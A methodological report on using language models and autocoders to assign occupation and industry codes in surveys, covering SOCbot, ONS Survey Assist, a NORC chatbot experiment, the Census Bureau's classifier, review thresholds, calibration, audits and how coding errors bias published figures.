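SOCbot builds this procedure into the questionnaire software. Patrick Sturgis, a survey methodologist at the London School of Economics who helped build SOCbot, described the steps in *In Conversation*, an interview series from Britain's National Centre for Research Methods. SOCbot first asks for the job title, then uses a search and a language model to try to match it to one of about 400 occupations. If the model is confident, the respondent gets no more questions about occupation. If several codes are equally plausible, SOCbot asks for a detail that would distinguish them. For example, it might ask somebody who answers "professor" whether the job is at a university or a research institute. It can also ask again when a reply contains a typing error.

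An ordinary survey asks every respondent the full set of questions because nobody codes the answers until later. SOCbot can therefore shorten the interview for people with clear job titles. It saves less time in a survey that also needs an industry code, because a title like "accountant" doesn't indicate what the employer makes or sells.

According to *SOCbot*, which also appeared in *Sociological Methods & Research* in June 2026, the system is about as reliable as trained human coders. But trained coders' agreement varies, from about half of the four-digit codes in the German studies to 95.1 percent in the English one, so an agency should compare SOCbot with its own coders on its own answers. It should also test the follow-up questions separately, because a system can agree with human coders about a vague answer without having obtained the fact needed to code it correctly.

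When the classification changes, the agency may have to recode old records. If the survey stopped after the job title, the answer on record may be a single word such as "professor", which gives little information for choosing a new code. The agency could avoid this by asking a random part of the sample the full set of questions.

### Survey Assist

ONS is building Survey Assist for the Transformed Labour Force Survey, an online survey with no interviewer to clarify answers. Software currently matches the answers to an index after the survey is over. Many answers are too vague to code, and by then it is too late to ask a follow-up question such as ONS's example, "what type of school do you work in?"

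Unlike SOCbot, Survey Assist starts with the survey's standard questions about the job and the industry. If the answer has no direct match among the industry codes, it uses a language model to assess whether more information would help. If so, the prototype asks one open and one closed question and codes the job again from all the answers. Official industry descriptions can be hard to read, so ONS is preparing plainer versions for use in the model's questions. It also intends to label the questions as AI-generated and let respondents skip them.

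In October 2025, when ONS published the tool's entry in the government register, the tool used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a fast, low-cost Google model, and might move to Gemini 2.0. Both models are now several generations old. The tool had not yet been deployed and assigned only industry codes, with occupation codes planned. ONS planned to try it in person with tens of people, then online with thousands of volunteers, and later possibly in a smaller survey. ONS expects the tool to improve the statistics, but it has not published results from these trials, so that expectation remains untested.

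Clerks check the tool's codes during the research phase, but ONS considers this impossible once the tool is in operation because of the volume. The tool doesn't reduce clerical coding in the Transformed Labour Force Survey, which already has none. The older Labour Force Survey does have some, and ONS plans to make the transformed survey its main measure of the labour market in 2027.

Instead of clerical review, ONS plans to run the tool regularly on a fixed set of answers that clerks have coded, and to report how many codes match and how much the questions vary. Analysts will also look into industries that seem over- or under-represented before publication. The fixed set is useful for detecting a change in the tool when Google updates the model. It's much less useful for testing the questions themselves, for two reasons:

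- The people in the set never saw the new questions, so there are no real replies to them. ONS plans to use its coded data to develop personas, simulated respondents who answer the model's questions during testing. A persona based on "I work in a school" has to invent the type of school or take it from the clerk's code. In the second case, the test is bound to favour that code.
- The clerks coded the original answers. If a clerk guessed "secondary school" and a follow-up question establishes that the school is a primary, the test counts the better code as an error.

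Clerks could instead code a random sample of live records, using the follow-up questions and replies. Coding 1,000 records each quarter would measure the tool's accuracy to within about 3 percentage points, and is feasible even when the full survey is far too large to review.

### A chatbot in 1,800 interviews

The most detailed public evidence on how respondents react comes from a July 2024 experiment by NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago. *AI-Assisted Conversational Interviewing* (Barari, Angbazo and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment, which randomly assigned members of an online market research panel to three versions of a web survey, with about 600 completed interviews for each. The survey covered the country's most important problem, the economy, news sources and, for people with jobs, their occupation. One group got no follow-up questions. In the second,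 a chatbot coded each answer and asked the respondent to confirm the code. In the third, the chatbot asked for more detail. It could ask at most one follow-up per answer.

For occupation, the chatbot chose among only the 23 major groups of the American SOC, using their names but no examples. Respondents said its choice was right in 85 percent of cases, and three human coders who checked a sample of 100 answers judged 83 percent right. These figures are not comparable with the four-digit results in Zambia. The school answer, for example, is much easier to code at this level because teachers and teaching assistants are in the same major group.

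The two checks differed more on precision. Respondents confirmed 92 percent of the occupation codes the chatbot assigned, while the human coders accepted 78 percent. Barari and colleagues attribute such gaps to acquiescence, the tendency to answer "yes" to a yes/no question. Across the survey's topics, respondents chose "none of the above" less than 5 percent of the time, while the coders used it for 10 to 40 percent of answers. This pattern appears for every topic, so it is unlikely to be explained by some respondents knowing better than the coders.

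A follow-up question can therefore lead people to a wrong code. If a chatbot asks a teaching assistant, "I recorded you as a teacher. Is that right?", the easy reply is yes. Asking "What do you mainly do there?" or offering a list that includes "something else" avoids this, although a list built from the model's candidate codes can still steer people if the right code is missing. Barari and colleagues suggest showing the chatbot's code as the suggested choice in a list, which still favours that code. For the same reason, ONS loses little by not asking respondents to confirm their final codes.

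The chatbot was poor at deciding whom to ask, sending a follow-up question about occupation to 366 of the 367 respondents in the third group who gave an answer. Asking nearly everyone doesn't show that it can tell a clear answer from a vague one, although Barari and colleagues see the frequent questions as a sign that it may recognise what each answer lacks. The experiment also can't show whether the extra detail improved the occupation codes, because the group without follow-ups chose an occupation from a list instead of describing it.

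The average interview took 6 minutes with requests for more detail and 3 minutes without follow-ups. With up to four follow-ups per person, that is about 45 seconds for each, including the wait for the chatbot. Part of the extra time came from typing answers that the group without follow-ups could pick from a list, so a question about a job may take less time. The extra time adds up in a labour survey that covers every member of a household, and a person who answers for somebody else may not know the missing detail. ONS intends to use Survey Assist in only one section of its survey at first.

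More people also quit the survey when they were asked follow-up questions. Of the 1,998 who started, 195 did not finish. The group without follow-ups lost 43 people, or about 7 percent, while the other two groups lost 88 and 64, or about 13 and 10 percent. Barari and colleagues report the 88 dropouts in the group that confirmed codes, but in their regression the extra dropout is among people who had to elaborate, so the labels may be swapped. Most of the extra dropout came at the first topic. Dropout after the occupation question barely changed, but by then the least patient people had left. A survey that opens with questions about work could lose more respondents at that point.

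Respondents who finished rated the survey only slightly worse, by less than 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. The chatbot used a model descended from GPT-3, and newer models may ask better questions. They should also be better at recognizing when an answer is already clear and needs no follow-up, which would reduce both the extra time and the dropout.

### Respondents who choose their own code

With a look-up tool, which uses no language model, the respondent types a few words and picks an occupation from a list of matches. In the English experiment, 86.8 percent of respondents got a code this way, and 97.2 percent said it described their job fairly or very well. Office coders working from the respondents' own descriptions of their jobs gave the same four-digit code only 64.7 percent of the time.

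The respondent knows the job and the coder knows the classification, so a mismatch alone doesn't show who is wrong. The repeated survey helps because everybody had the same job both times. Assuming each job has one right code, anyone who picked two different codes was wrong at least once. Only 60 percent of respondents picked the same code twice. At least half the codes chosen by the other 40 percent were therefore wrong, which is at least 20 percent of all the codes respondents chose. The same calculation for office coding gives at least 13 percent. People's satisfaction with their code is a weak test of whether it is right.

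Interviewers help more respondents get an occupation code. In the ninth round of Next Steps, a British study that has followed the same people for years, 90 percent of respondents got a code from a look-up tool when an interviewer was involved, compared with 82 percent on the web. Office coders could code 99 percent. *Navigating challenges in occupation data collection in a mixed-mode longitudinal survey* (2025) recommends adding office coding for people whose look-up code is missing or doubtful.

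Shorter lists of broad categories are quicker and cheaper for the agency but less accurate. In *Industry and occupation coding* (2026), members of a British panel chose their own categories. At one digit, their choices matched the office codes for 61.7 percent of industries and 55.8 percent of occupations. At two digits, agreement was only 45.8 percent. Very detailed lists can lead people to give up. *Dropout Rates and Response Times of an Occupation Search Tree* examined a 2010 web survey in which people searched for their job among 1,700 titles in three steps. Many gave up, and in the last step they did so because the lists were long.

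These results support a design in which the respondent supplies facts and the system applies the definitions. A teaching assistant can easily say who plans the lessons, but may not know whether ISCO counts the job as professional or service work. For the same reason, the closed question in Survey Assist should offer kinds of school rather than industry titles.

### Comparing new answers with old ones

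Follow-up questions can change the published figures even when the jobs stay the same. Suppose that 50 of every 1,000 school workers write only "school" and the old software leaves them uncoded. Once a model asks what type of school, these people are added to primary and secondary education, and both industries appear to have grown. The new figures may well be better, but the apparent growth comes only from the change in coding. ONS is also preparing for a new edition of the SIC. If it introduced that edition, the transformed survey and the follow-up questions together, it would be hard to tell which had changed a figure.

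In testing, Survey Assist shows both the revised code and the code it would have given without the follow-up questions. If ONS stored both codes in the live survey, analysts could calculate how much the questions changed the figures for each industry. ONS's entry mentions only that codes from follow-up questions will probably be flagged, which would not be enough for this calculation. SOCbot can code answers from earlier surveys, so an agency could use the same system for old and new years. But for people with clear job titles, it skips questions that earlier respondents had to answer, so it can't reproduce the codes the old method would have given them.

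Comparing the two codes still doesn't account for people who drop out because of the extra questions. To measure that effect, the agency would have to skip the follow-ups for a random part of the sample for about a year. This group would also show whether the questions change later answers in the survey.

A model may also word its questions differently for two people with the same answer, or for everybody after an update. ONS aims to keep this variation small. For common cases, an agency could remove it by running the model on last year's answers, finding the questions it would have asked most often, and adding those to the questionnaire in fixed wording. Everybody who writes "school" would then get the same question about the type of school every year, and the model would only have to write questions for answers that the designers hadn't anticipated. Data Science Campus has suggested a similar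 use for ClassifAI's follow-up questions, to help questionnaire designers find persistent problems with the wording.

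## Choosing which records go to human coders

Some answers remain hard to code even after a good follow-up question, so an agency must decide which of a program's codes to accept without review. The best case to study is the autocoder the Census Bureau added to the American Community Survey in late 2025, because the bureau has published its threshold and coding rates.

### The Census Bureau's new autocoder

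The Bureau first tried a search that found the closest entry for each answer. *Improving the American Community Survey's Industry and Occupation Autocoding Process* (Zakrzeski, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes this search, which used the embedding model gte-large, tuned on the Bureau's own indexes. On 10,449 public survey records, the search assigned the best code for both industry and occupation 51 percent of the time, compared with 29 percent for the 2012 autocoder. It needed little training data and could add new job titles without retraining. But Beckhusen and colleagues list drawbacks, including plausible but wrong matches and trouble with fine distinctions. After testing various models, the Bureau's contractors chose a classifier instead.

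The classifier is built on Llama, Meta's open language model, which processes all the written answers about a job together. One classification head then computes a probability for every industry code, and a second head does the same for every occupation code. Because both heads use the same representation of the text, an employer called "Hospital" makes health care occupations more likely, and the job title "registered nurse" makes the health care industry more likely. The 2012 autocoder also used the respondent's age, sex and education, but the new one uses only the written answers.

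The developers trained the model on answers that clerks coded in 2024. They used LoRA, which keeps Llama's billions of weights fixed and trains a much smaller set of added weights. Before launch, they trained it further on selected cases from 2023 and on "problematic" cases.

| Share of records | 2012 autocoder | New autocoder |
|---|---|---|
| Industry code accepted | 54% | 70% |
| Occupation code accepted | 43% | 68% |
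| Both accepted | 28% | 52% |
| At least one accepted (calculated) | 69% | 86% |

Under the older system, clerks received both codes if either one scored too low, and the reported drop in cases suggests that this rule still applies. The share of records that need a clerk fell from 72 to 48 percent, a drop of a third, which is close to the 32 percent reduction in cases (about 500,000 a year) that Beckhusen and colleagues report. Clerks therefore still handle the 34 percent of records for which the autocoder was confident about one code but not the other. The rule takes clerks more time, but seeing both codes lets them notice a pair that doesn't fit together.

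The new autocoder takes about six hours to run, compared with 20 minutes for the old one, and needs a cloud computing service. Beckhusen and colleagues also caution that fixed rules or approximate text matching handle some survey answers better and more cheaply.

### Setting the threshold

The new autocoder accepts a code if its probability is at least 0.82, which gives an error rate of about 6 percent, the most that the Bureau allows its clerks. To find such a threshold, developers work down a list of codes sorted by score, as the Bureau did for the 1990 Census, until the error rate reaches the limit. They use held-out data, which are records with reference codes that they kept out of the training. Here is an invented example with 10,000 held-out codes:

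| Confidence score | Codes | Wrong | Coding rate so far | Error rate so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 to 1 | 4,000 | 80 | 40% | 2.0% |
| 0.90 to 0.95 | 1,200 | 90 | 52% | 3.3% |
| 0.82 to 0.90 | 1,600 | 224 | 68% | 5.8% |
| 0.70 to 0.82 | 1,000 | 240 | 78% | 8.1% |
| Below 0.70 | 2,200 | 1,100 | 100% | 17.3% |

With a limit of 6 percent, the developers would set the threshold at 0.82. The codes just above it are much less accurate than average. Between 0.82 and 0.90, 14 percent are wrong. Sending them to clerks would improve the data only if clerks made fewer mistakes on the same records.

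The choice can be written as a formula. Let p be the probability that the autocoder's code is right, h the probability that a clerk would get the record wrong, L the cost of a wrong code and C the cost of the clerk's time. Referral is worthwhile if the expected cost of accepting the code, (1 − p) × L, is more than the expected cost of referring it, h × L + C. That is the case when:

p < 1 − h − C ÷ L

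If clerks get 10 percent of such records wrong and a review costs 5 percent as much as an error, the threshold should be 0.85. If clerks get 25 percent wrong, it should be 0.70. No agency knows what a wrong code costs in dollars, but the formula shows that the right threshold depends on how well people code the doubtful records, not just how well the program does. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026), which proposes rules for software that reads financial documents, includes reviewers' errors in its costs for the same reason.

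That paper also recommends that developers set the threshold on one set of records and measure the error rate on another that they haven't touched. If the error rate is too high, they shouldn't keep adjusting the threshold until the test comes out right, because the second set would then no longer be a fair check. The Bureau's further training also changes the scores, so a threshold of 0.82 chosen beforehand may not give 6 percent afterward. Beckhusen and colleagues don't say whether the Bureau checked the threshold again.

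Some agencies start from how much review they can do. *Breaking the HISCO Barrier* (2024) describes OccCANINE, a model that codes historical job titles. It recommends that users check at least 100 random records from their own data, then a small sample around the intended threshold. It then recommends choosing a threshold that fits either an accuracy target or the amount of review they can do. A sample of 100 can reveal that a system is unsuitable, but if 6 of the 100 codes are wrong, the margin of error on that 6% error rate is nearly 5 percentage points either way.

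*Lessons learned developing and using a machine learning model* (2021) describes a project that used software to read 2.3 million handwritten occupation codes from a Norwegian census. Correcting the 3 to 4 percent of images with the lowest confidence scores gave the largest gains, and reviewing more added too little to justify the work. The team chose a threshold of 0.65, which left 68,000 images (2.93 percent) for people to review and gave an estimated accuracy of 97 percent. Reading three digits is much easier than choosing among hundreds of occupations, so a model that assigns occupation codes will need far more human review.

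### Calibration

A confidence score is calibrated if it matches how often the codes are right, as it did for Insee's trained classifier. The invented scores above are roughly calibrated, because 86 percent of the codes scored between 0.82 and 0.90 are right. If only 70 percent were right, the model would be overconfident.

Developers can often reduce overconfidence by dividing the head's raw scores by a fixed number before converting them into probabilities. They choose the number that makes the probabilities best fit a held-out set. For the person who sells meat, the raw scores of 2.0, 1.5 and 0.5 gave probabilities of 55, 33 and 12 percent. If the developers divide the scores by 2, the probabilities become 44, 35 and 21 percent, and the code for a butcher's shop (4721) still comes first.

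An agency can set a threshold from a table like the one above without calibrated scores, as long as right codes generally score higher than wrong ones. Calibration matters when the agency treats the scores as probabilities, as in the referral formula. Calibrated scores also let the agency estimate the error rate without reference codes, since the average of 1 − p over the accepted codes is the expected share of wrong codes. This is an easy monthly check, but it fails if the answers change and the scores don't change with them.

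Scores can also be calibrated on average but not for each code. A model might be underconfident about nurses and overconfident about an "all other" category, and the two errors would cancel out in the average. An agency with enough held-out records should check calibration separately for its large or doubtful categories.

### What a 6 percent error rate means

Suppose the autocoder assigns both codes to 100,000 records. If the 6 percent refers to records, 6,000 of them have an error. If it refers to each code separately, there are 6,000 wrong industry codes and 6,000 wrong occupation codes, and the number of records affected depends on how often both errors fall on the same record:

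| Errors in the two codes | Records with at least one error |
|---|---|
| Always on the same records | 6,000 |
| Independent of each other | 11,640 |
| Never on the same record | 12,000 |

The middle figure is 1 − 0.94², or about 11.6 percent, which assumes the two codes are fully independent. That is unlikely, because a vague answer makes both codes harder to assign and both heads rely on the same processing of the text. The real number under this interpretation is therefore probably lower than 11,640.

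Beckhusen and colleagues don't define the 6 percent, but indirect evidence from U.S. Census Bureau documents suggests separate rates for each code. The two heads produce separate probabilities, and the Bureau reports separate coding rates for industry and occupation. Thompson and colleagues also measured the 2012 autocoder's disagreement with clerks separately for each code. The Bureau's coding standard requires a plan that defines what counts as an error. It also requires the Bureau to release its documentation on request unless the law protects it, so a user of the data could ask for the definition.

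The difference matters for anyone who uses both codes, for example to count nurses who work outside hospitals. A record can be accepted when each code has a probability of 0.82, but if the errors are independent, the chance that both are right is only about 67 percent (0.82²). An agency that publishes such tables should also set a threshold for the pair of codes. The autocoder now assigns both codes to over a million of the survey's records a year, so an error rate of 6 to 12 percent would put a wrong code on roughly 60,000 to 120,000 of them.

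### Other signals for referral

A model that writes its codes as text has no classification head, so developers need another way to identify doubtful records. They can use the probabilities of the tokens that make up the code, or ask the model how confident it is. Langezaal and colleagues note that both methods are poorly calibrated compared with the scores of ordinary classifiers. They suggest calibrating the model on a limited set of records that experts have already coded. This works if the scores are merely too high, but not if right and wrong codes get the same scores, as Insee found when its models stated their confidence.

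Agreement between runs is often a better signal. The agency runs several models, or one model several times, and sends a record to a clerk when the codes differ. Repeated runs of one model mainly identify records where the choice between codes is close. They miss mistakes that the model makes every time, such as giving bookkeepers the code for accounting clerks. Comparing different models can catch these mistakes when the models don't share them. Each extra run adds to the cost, and five runs give only a few levels of agreement, which makes it hard to set a threshold that matches the clerks' capacity.

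The Census Bureau's two autocoders are unusually different, because the old one matches words and phrases and the new one doesn't. The old one takes only 20 minutes to run, so using both would add little time. Records to which the two assign different codes with high confidence would be good candidates for human review. Beckhusen and colleagues state that the old autocoder still provides value, but they don't mention using it this way.

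Signals can also be combined. *A Confidence-Diversity Framework for Calibrating AI Judgement in Accessible Qualitative Coding Tasks* (2025) uses confidence and a measure of diversity to sort coded passages into groups for automatic acceptance, light audit and full review. Its method sent only 4.7 percent of cases to expert audit. The share would probably be much larger for a system that chooses among hundreds of occupations, since qualitative researchers usually sort text into a handful of themes.

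### What reaches the clerks

According to the *2016 American Community Survey Content Test Evaluation Report* (Martínez, Montalvo and Oliver, 2017), the remaining records go to clerks in batches of up to 100. A clerk passes a record to a specialist referralist when the answers contain too little information or contradict each other, or when the index or the rules require it. The clerk refers the whole record even if only one code is in doubt, and the referralist can change both the occupation and industry codes.

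Removing the easy records raises the referral rate even if the number of referrals stays the same. In the late 2000s, when clerks coded everything, about 18 percent of answers went to referralists. If the autocoders had taken none of those answers, referrals would make up 25 percent of the clerks' work under the old autocoder (18 ÷ 72) and 38 percent under the new one (18 ÷ 48). Beckhusen and colleagues advise watching whether a higher referral rate cancels out the savings, but the number of referrals is the better figure to watch because it reflects the referralists' workload.

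Clerical hours will also fall by less than the number of cases. Suppose the new autocoder reduces the clerks' work from 72 to 48 of every 100 records, and the 24 it takes over need half as much clerical time each as the 48 that remain. The number of cases falls by 33 percent, but clerical hours fall by only 20 percent, because the 24 easier records took as much time as 12 of the harder ones.

The 6 percent limit has another problem, because it is applied to averages over different records. Suppose clerks get 2 percent of the easier half of the records wrong and 10 percent of the harder half, so they meet the limit exactly. If an autocoder then takes over the easier half with a 6 percent error rate, it also meets the limit, but the total error rate rises to 8 percent. The clerks' error rate rises to 10 percent, so they appear to have become worse, although they code the hard records as well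 as before. To avoid this, an agency has to compare the autocoder and the clerks on the same records, as the team behind the 2012 autocoder did.

More detailed answers don't necessarily reduce human coders' work. Martínez and colleagues tested new wording for the job questions and raised the limit on the answer about duties from 60 to 100 characters. People wrote more, but clerks referred significantly more records to referralists, and the median coding time didn't change.

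### Showing clerks the program's suggestions

A program can still suggest codes to the clerk for records it doesn't code itself. The best test with expert coders is in *OPERAS decision support system versus manual job coding* (Langezaal, van den Broek and colleagues, 2025). Five French coders each coded one set of 326 job descriptions by hand and a similar set with OPERAS, which shows three suggested codes and an estimated chance that each is right.

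| | By hand | With OPERAS |
|---|---|---|
| Median time per description | 60.8 seconds | 38.0 seconds |
| Mean time per description | 83.5 seconds | 62.9 seconds |
| Kappa between coders, occupation | 0.56 to 0.61 | 0.61 to 0.70 |
| Kappa between coders, industry | 0.34 to 0.61 | 0.38 to 0.61 |

The published saving of 37.5 percent is based on median times. A budget depends on total time, and therefore on the mean, which fell by only 25 percent. Hard descriptions take up much of the total time, and suggestions seem to speed up their coding less. The coders already had a tool for finding codes, but three of the five used OPERAS first and all were new to it, so practice could have changed the result in either direction. Time could be measured for only 74 percent of the records because some screen recordings were missing.

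Setting a score above which codes are accepted automatically can reduce coders' work further. Langezaal and colleagues cite estimated workload reductions of 19.7 to 55.7 percent when OPERAS automatically accepts codes with scores above 95 percent.

The higher kappa is harder to interpret because coders who see the same three suggestions will agree more often even if the suggestions are wrong. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) warn in *Bias in the Loop* that agreement can therefore overstate quality. In the OPERAS trial, the distribution of codes over broad groups didn't differ significantly between the two methods, which is reassuring about the totals but doesn't rule out errors in individual records.

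Beck and colleagues ran an experiment in which 2,784 online workers checked emission figures. The researchers had taken the figures from company reports but presented them as the work of an AI, and some were deliberately wrong. Workers who had to enter the correct value whenever they rejected a figure accepted more wrong figures but also rejected fewer correct ones, so their overall accuracy was no worse. A bonus for the most accurate workers made no difference. Workers who were sceptical of AI caught more errors.

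The kind of error mattered most. The workers caught 82 percent of misspelled numbers, but only 31 percent of the errors that required understanding the definitions. A wrong occupation code is usually of the second kind, because it looks like any other code until someone reads the definition. Professional coders know the definitions far better than online workers do, so they may resist wrong suggestions more. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) also found that language-model suggestions influenced online workers' labels, but it leaves open whether experts are less affected.

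Since the effect on experts is uncertain, an agency should measure it. It should track how often its own clerks accept wrong suggestions and change correct ones, which is more informative than how often they agree with each other. Showing several candidates instead of one, and making it as easy to reject a suggestion as to accept it, should reduce the influence of the first code. Thompson and colleagues proposed using rejected codes only to sort the work, so that a clerk receives a batch of likely nurses, for example, and can focus on the details that distinguish one kind from another. This could save time without showing the clerk a specific code for each record, although the batch itself also suggests an answer.

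### Auditing the records nobody reviews

A score threshold doesn't catch wrong codes that have high scores. If an autocoder gives restaurant "crew members" the code for ship crews with a score of 0.95, the error repeats every month without a clerk reviewing it. Clerks therefore need to code a random sample of the accepted records without seeing the program's codes. Mixing these records into ordinary batches keeps clerks from treating them differently. The Norwegian project first reviewed only the images with the lowest scores or invalid codes, and *More efficient manual review of automatically transcribed tabular data* (2023) suggests adding a random 3 percent of those with high scores.

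With an error rate of 6 percent, a sample of 1,000 accepted records has a margin of error of about 1.5 percentage points. That is enough to detect a rise to 9 percent, but the sample gives almost no information about rare occupations. For the 2012 autocoder, the Bureau drew monthly samples that covered every code and included more of the codes with high disagreement. This kind of sample finds problems faster, but the results must be weighted to estimate the overall error rate. Suppose 95,000 accepted records belong to ordinary codes with a 4 percent error rate and 5,000 belong to problem codes with a 40 percent error rate. An audit of 500 records from each group would find errors in 22 percent of its sample, while the true rate is 5.8 percent (0.95 × 4 + 0.05 × 40).

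An audit also misses errors that clerks share with the program. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Changes in the Occupation Estimates of Office and Administrative Support Workers* (2025) reports that a planned change in coding procedures moved many answers into the leftover category "Office and Administrative Support Workers, All Other" in the 2024 data. The Bureau found the cause by comparing the written answers from 2023 and 2024, and the problem lasted into the first months of 2025. To catch such errors, an agency has to compare each category's share with earlier years and read the answers behind any sudden change.

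This error occurred in 2024, before the new autocoder went into use, but the autocoder was trained on that year's clerical codes. If those codes included the misplaced answers, the model could have learned to repeat the mistake. The extra training on 2023 records and problematic cases may have corrected this, but Beckhusen and colleagues don't say which problems it addressed.

The next round of training data will lack human-coded examples of typical easy records, because clerks now code only the 48 percent of records that the autocoder found hard. If the Bureau fills this gap with the autocoder's own codes, the new version will inherit the old version's mistakes. A random audit sample provides human codes for easy records too, and the Bureau could use part of it for training and the rest to set the next threshold.

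## What coding errors do to published figures

An audit can establish that 6 percent of an autocoder's accepted codes are wrong, but that rate doesn't measure the error in the shares and totals that agencies publish. An occupation's share can be almost exact despite many coding errors if about as many workers are wrongly coded into the occupation as out of it. If most of the errors go in one direction, even a few can make the share badly off.

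### From wrong codes to a wrong share

Suppose an agency wants the share of workers in one category, such as service and sales jobs. Its coder may be a person or a program. The detection rate is the proportion of workers in the category who get its code (another name for recall). The false-positive rate is the proportion of all other workers who get the code by mistake. On average, the agency will publish:

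published share = true share × detection rate + (1 − true share) × false-positive rate

If the true share is 25 percent, the detection rate 80 percent and the false-positive rate 5 percent, that gives:

0.25 × 0.80 + 0.75 × 0.05 = 0.20 + 0.0375 = 23.75 percent

The coder misses 5 percent of all workers and wrongly adds 3.75 percent, so the figure is 1.25 percentage points too low. This is misclassification bias, which comes from wrong codes rather than from sampling.

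Zambia's 2022 labour survey has records for 7,701 employed people. In a simple random sample of that size, the standard error of a 25 percent share (its typical distance from the truth through chance alone) is √(0.25 × 0.75 ÷ 7,701), or about 0.5 percentage points. The bias of 1.25 points is two and a half times as large. The usual 95 percent confidence interval around the estimate of 23.75 percent runs from about 22.8 to 24.7 percent, which excludes the true value of 25 percent.

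A larger sample doesn't reduce the bias, because neither rate depends on how many people the agency interviews. With 770,100 records, the standard error falls to 0.05 points but the bias stays at 1.25, so the agency would publish the wrong figure with more confidence. Kloos, Meertens and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing Correction Methods to Reduce Misclassification Bias*, point out that researchers sometimes mistake this low variance for accuracy because they assume noise cancels out in a big dataset.

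Published changes over time are also too small. If the true share rises from 25 to 27 percent, the published share rises from 23.75 to 25.25 percent, so a 2-point rise appears as 1.5 points. The published change, whether a rise or a fall, is the true change multiplied by the difference between the two rates (0.80 − 0.05 = 0.75).

Overall accuracy is a poor guide to this bias. The coder in the example is wrong about the category for 8.75 percent of workers. A coder with a detection rate of 70 percent and a false-positive rate of 10 percent is wrong for 15 percent of them, yet its errors cancel out and it produces the correct share of 25 percent (0.175 + 0.075). It would still show the 2-point rise as 1.2 points, so an agency comparing two systems should check both the level and the trend.

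### When errors cancel

Errors cancel when the coder wrongly adds as many people as it misses. With the original rates, that happens only when the true share is 20 percent:

| True share | Published share |
|---|---|
| 40% | 35% |
| 25% | 23.75% |
| 20% | 20% |
| 10% | 12.5% |
| 2% | 6.5% |

Coding errors shrink large categories and inflate small ones. A small category gains people because nearly everybody is outside it, so even a low false-positive rate adds many workers. Epidemiologists know this problem well from tests for rare diseases, according to *A Bayesian Approach for Accurate Classification-Based Aggregates* (2019). Kloos and colleagues give an example in which a category covers 2 percent of the population, and the classifier is right for 94 percent of the people in it and 97 percent of everyone else. The classifier puts 4.8 percent of the population in the category, more than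 double the true share.

For a detailed occupation code, the false-positive rate is usually far below 5 percent, because a coder's mistakes are spread over hundreds of codes. The risk of a higher rate is greatest for codes that a system tends to overuse, since it wrongly assigns them to people in many other occupations.

Many errors also disappear when an agency adds detailed codes into broad groups. When ONS moved its surveys to the 2020 edition of the British SOC in January 2021, a fault in the handling of extra details in the coding index gave some people the wrong occupation. For example, the index has two entries for a financial accountant at a coal mine, one marked "qualified", and they lead to occupations in different parts of the classification. ONS (2022) estimated the effect of the fault using people it had interviewed both before and after the change who had been in the same job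 for at least a year. The net effect on the nine major groups ranged from −0.2 to +0.3 percent. Among the 412 four-digit occupations, however, ONS rated 209 as potentially highly affected, meaning that the fault could have affected more than half of the cases in each, though most of those cases probably still had the right code.

ONS also found that workers in the highly affected occupations resembled the whole workforce in age, sex, ethnicity and region, and took this as a sign that the fault caused no overall bias. This is weak evidence, because the miscoded people within those occupations could still differ from the rest.

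The formula counts every worker equally. In a business register, a wrong code moves a firm's whole turnover to another industry, so miscoding one large firm can distort a table of industry turnover more than miscoding hundreds of small ones.

### Zambia's workforce under two coders

Rossow and colleagues had GPT-5 mini recode the 7,701 records, which already had the interviewers' codes. The changes in the occupation groups were large:

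| Occupation group | Interviewers | GPT-5 mini | Records that left | Records that joined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Services and sales workers | 27.7% | 32.8% | 395 | 788 |
| Skilled agricultural, forestry and fishery workers | 16.0% | 18.1% | 122 | 282 |
| Elementary occupations | 15.7% | 14.9% | 501 | 436 |
| Managers | 8.9% | 1.8% | 595 | 51 |
| Plant and machine operators | 5.4% | 7.6% | 47 | 217 |
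| Armed forces | 1.6% | 0.03% | 126 | 1 |

Across all ten major groups, the model disagreed with the interviewer on 2,374 records, or 31 percent. Most of these disagreements offset one another, so the net shift between groups was only 853 records, or 11 percent. The clearest example is elementary occupations, where the two coders disagreed on 937 records but the group's share fell by only 0.8 percentage points.

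Manufacturing's share fell from 9.4 to 7.7 percent and that of agriculture, forestry and fishing from 25.4 to 23.7 percent, while trade's share rose from 26.3 to 28.8 percent. Rossow and colleagues conclude that Zambia may be turning into a service economy without manufacturing-led growth, to a greater extent than previously thought.

The 5-point jump is weaker evidence that Zambia is moving towards services than it appears. The jump is in an occupation group, not in the service sector. Service industries together, from trade to domestic work, rose by about 3.3 points, from 58 to 61 percent. Part of the occupational jump probably comes from traders whom the interviewers had coded as managers, although the published tables don't show where each record went. Recoding one year also changes only that year's level, so showing a trend would require at least two years coded by the same method.

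It is also uncertain whether the model's shares are closer to the truth, because experts have not coded these 7,701 records. GPT-5 mini matched the experts more often than the interviewers did on a sample from the 2023 survey, but a more accurate coder can still have a larger bias in a particular category. External records could settle some cases. For example, the defence ministry's rough count of soldiers could help explain why the model removed nearly everybody from the armed forces category. The shares also come from raw counts without survey weights, so they wouldn't estimate the national workforce even if every code were right.

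### False job changes

Coding errors can offset one another in a table of occupations, but they rarely do in a table of job changes, because any difference between a person's two codes appears as a move. For example, if an agency interviews a nurse who never changes jobs and codes her as a nurse, a midwife and a nurse in three successive years, that one error creates two false job changes.

Even if only 6 percent of codes are wrong each year and the errors are independent, about 12 percent of people who stay in the same occupation will appear to have changed it from one year to the next. The true rate of change may be lower than that, and the totals for each occupation may still be accurate.

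The best estimates come from the Current Population Survey, the monthly American survey behind the unemployment rate. Before 1994, the survey asked people to describe their jobs at each interview, and coders saw only the latest description. Since then it has used dependent interviewing, in which the interviewer asks whether the person's employer or duties have changed and, if not, keeps the old code. In *Confused about Careers?*, Carrillo-Tudela, Darougheh and Visschers (2025) used the difference between the two designs to estimate how often workers in each occupation are coded to each of the others, and then removed the false changes of occupation. With three-digit codes, the correction lowered yearly occupational mobility from 45 percent to about 20 percent. Among people who had changed employers, it lowered mobility less, from over 60 to around 50 percent, because many of them really had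 changed occupation.

The method assumes that errors in independent coding cancel out, leaving the total for each occupation right. This may be roughly true when many clerks with different habits do the coding, but it's less plausible for a single language model that consistently favours certain codes.

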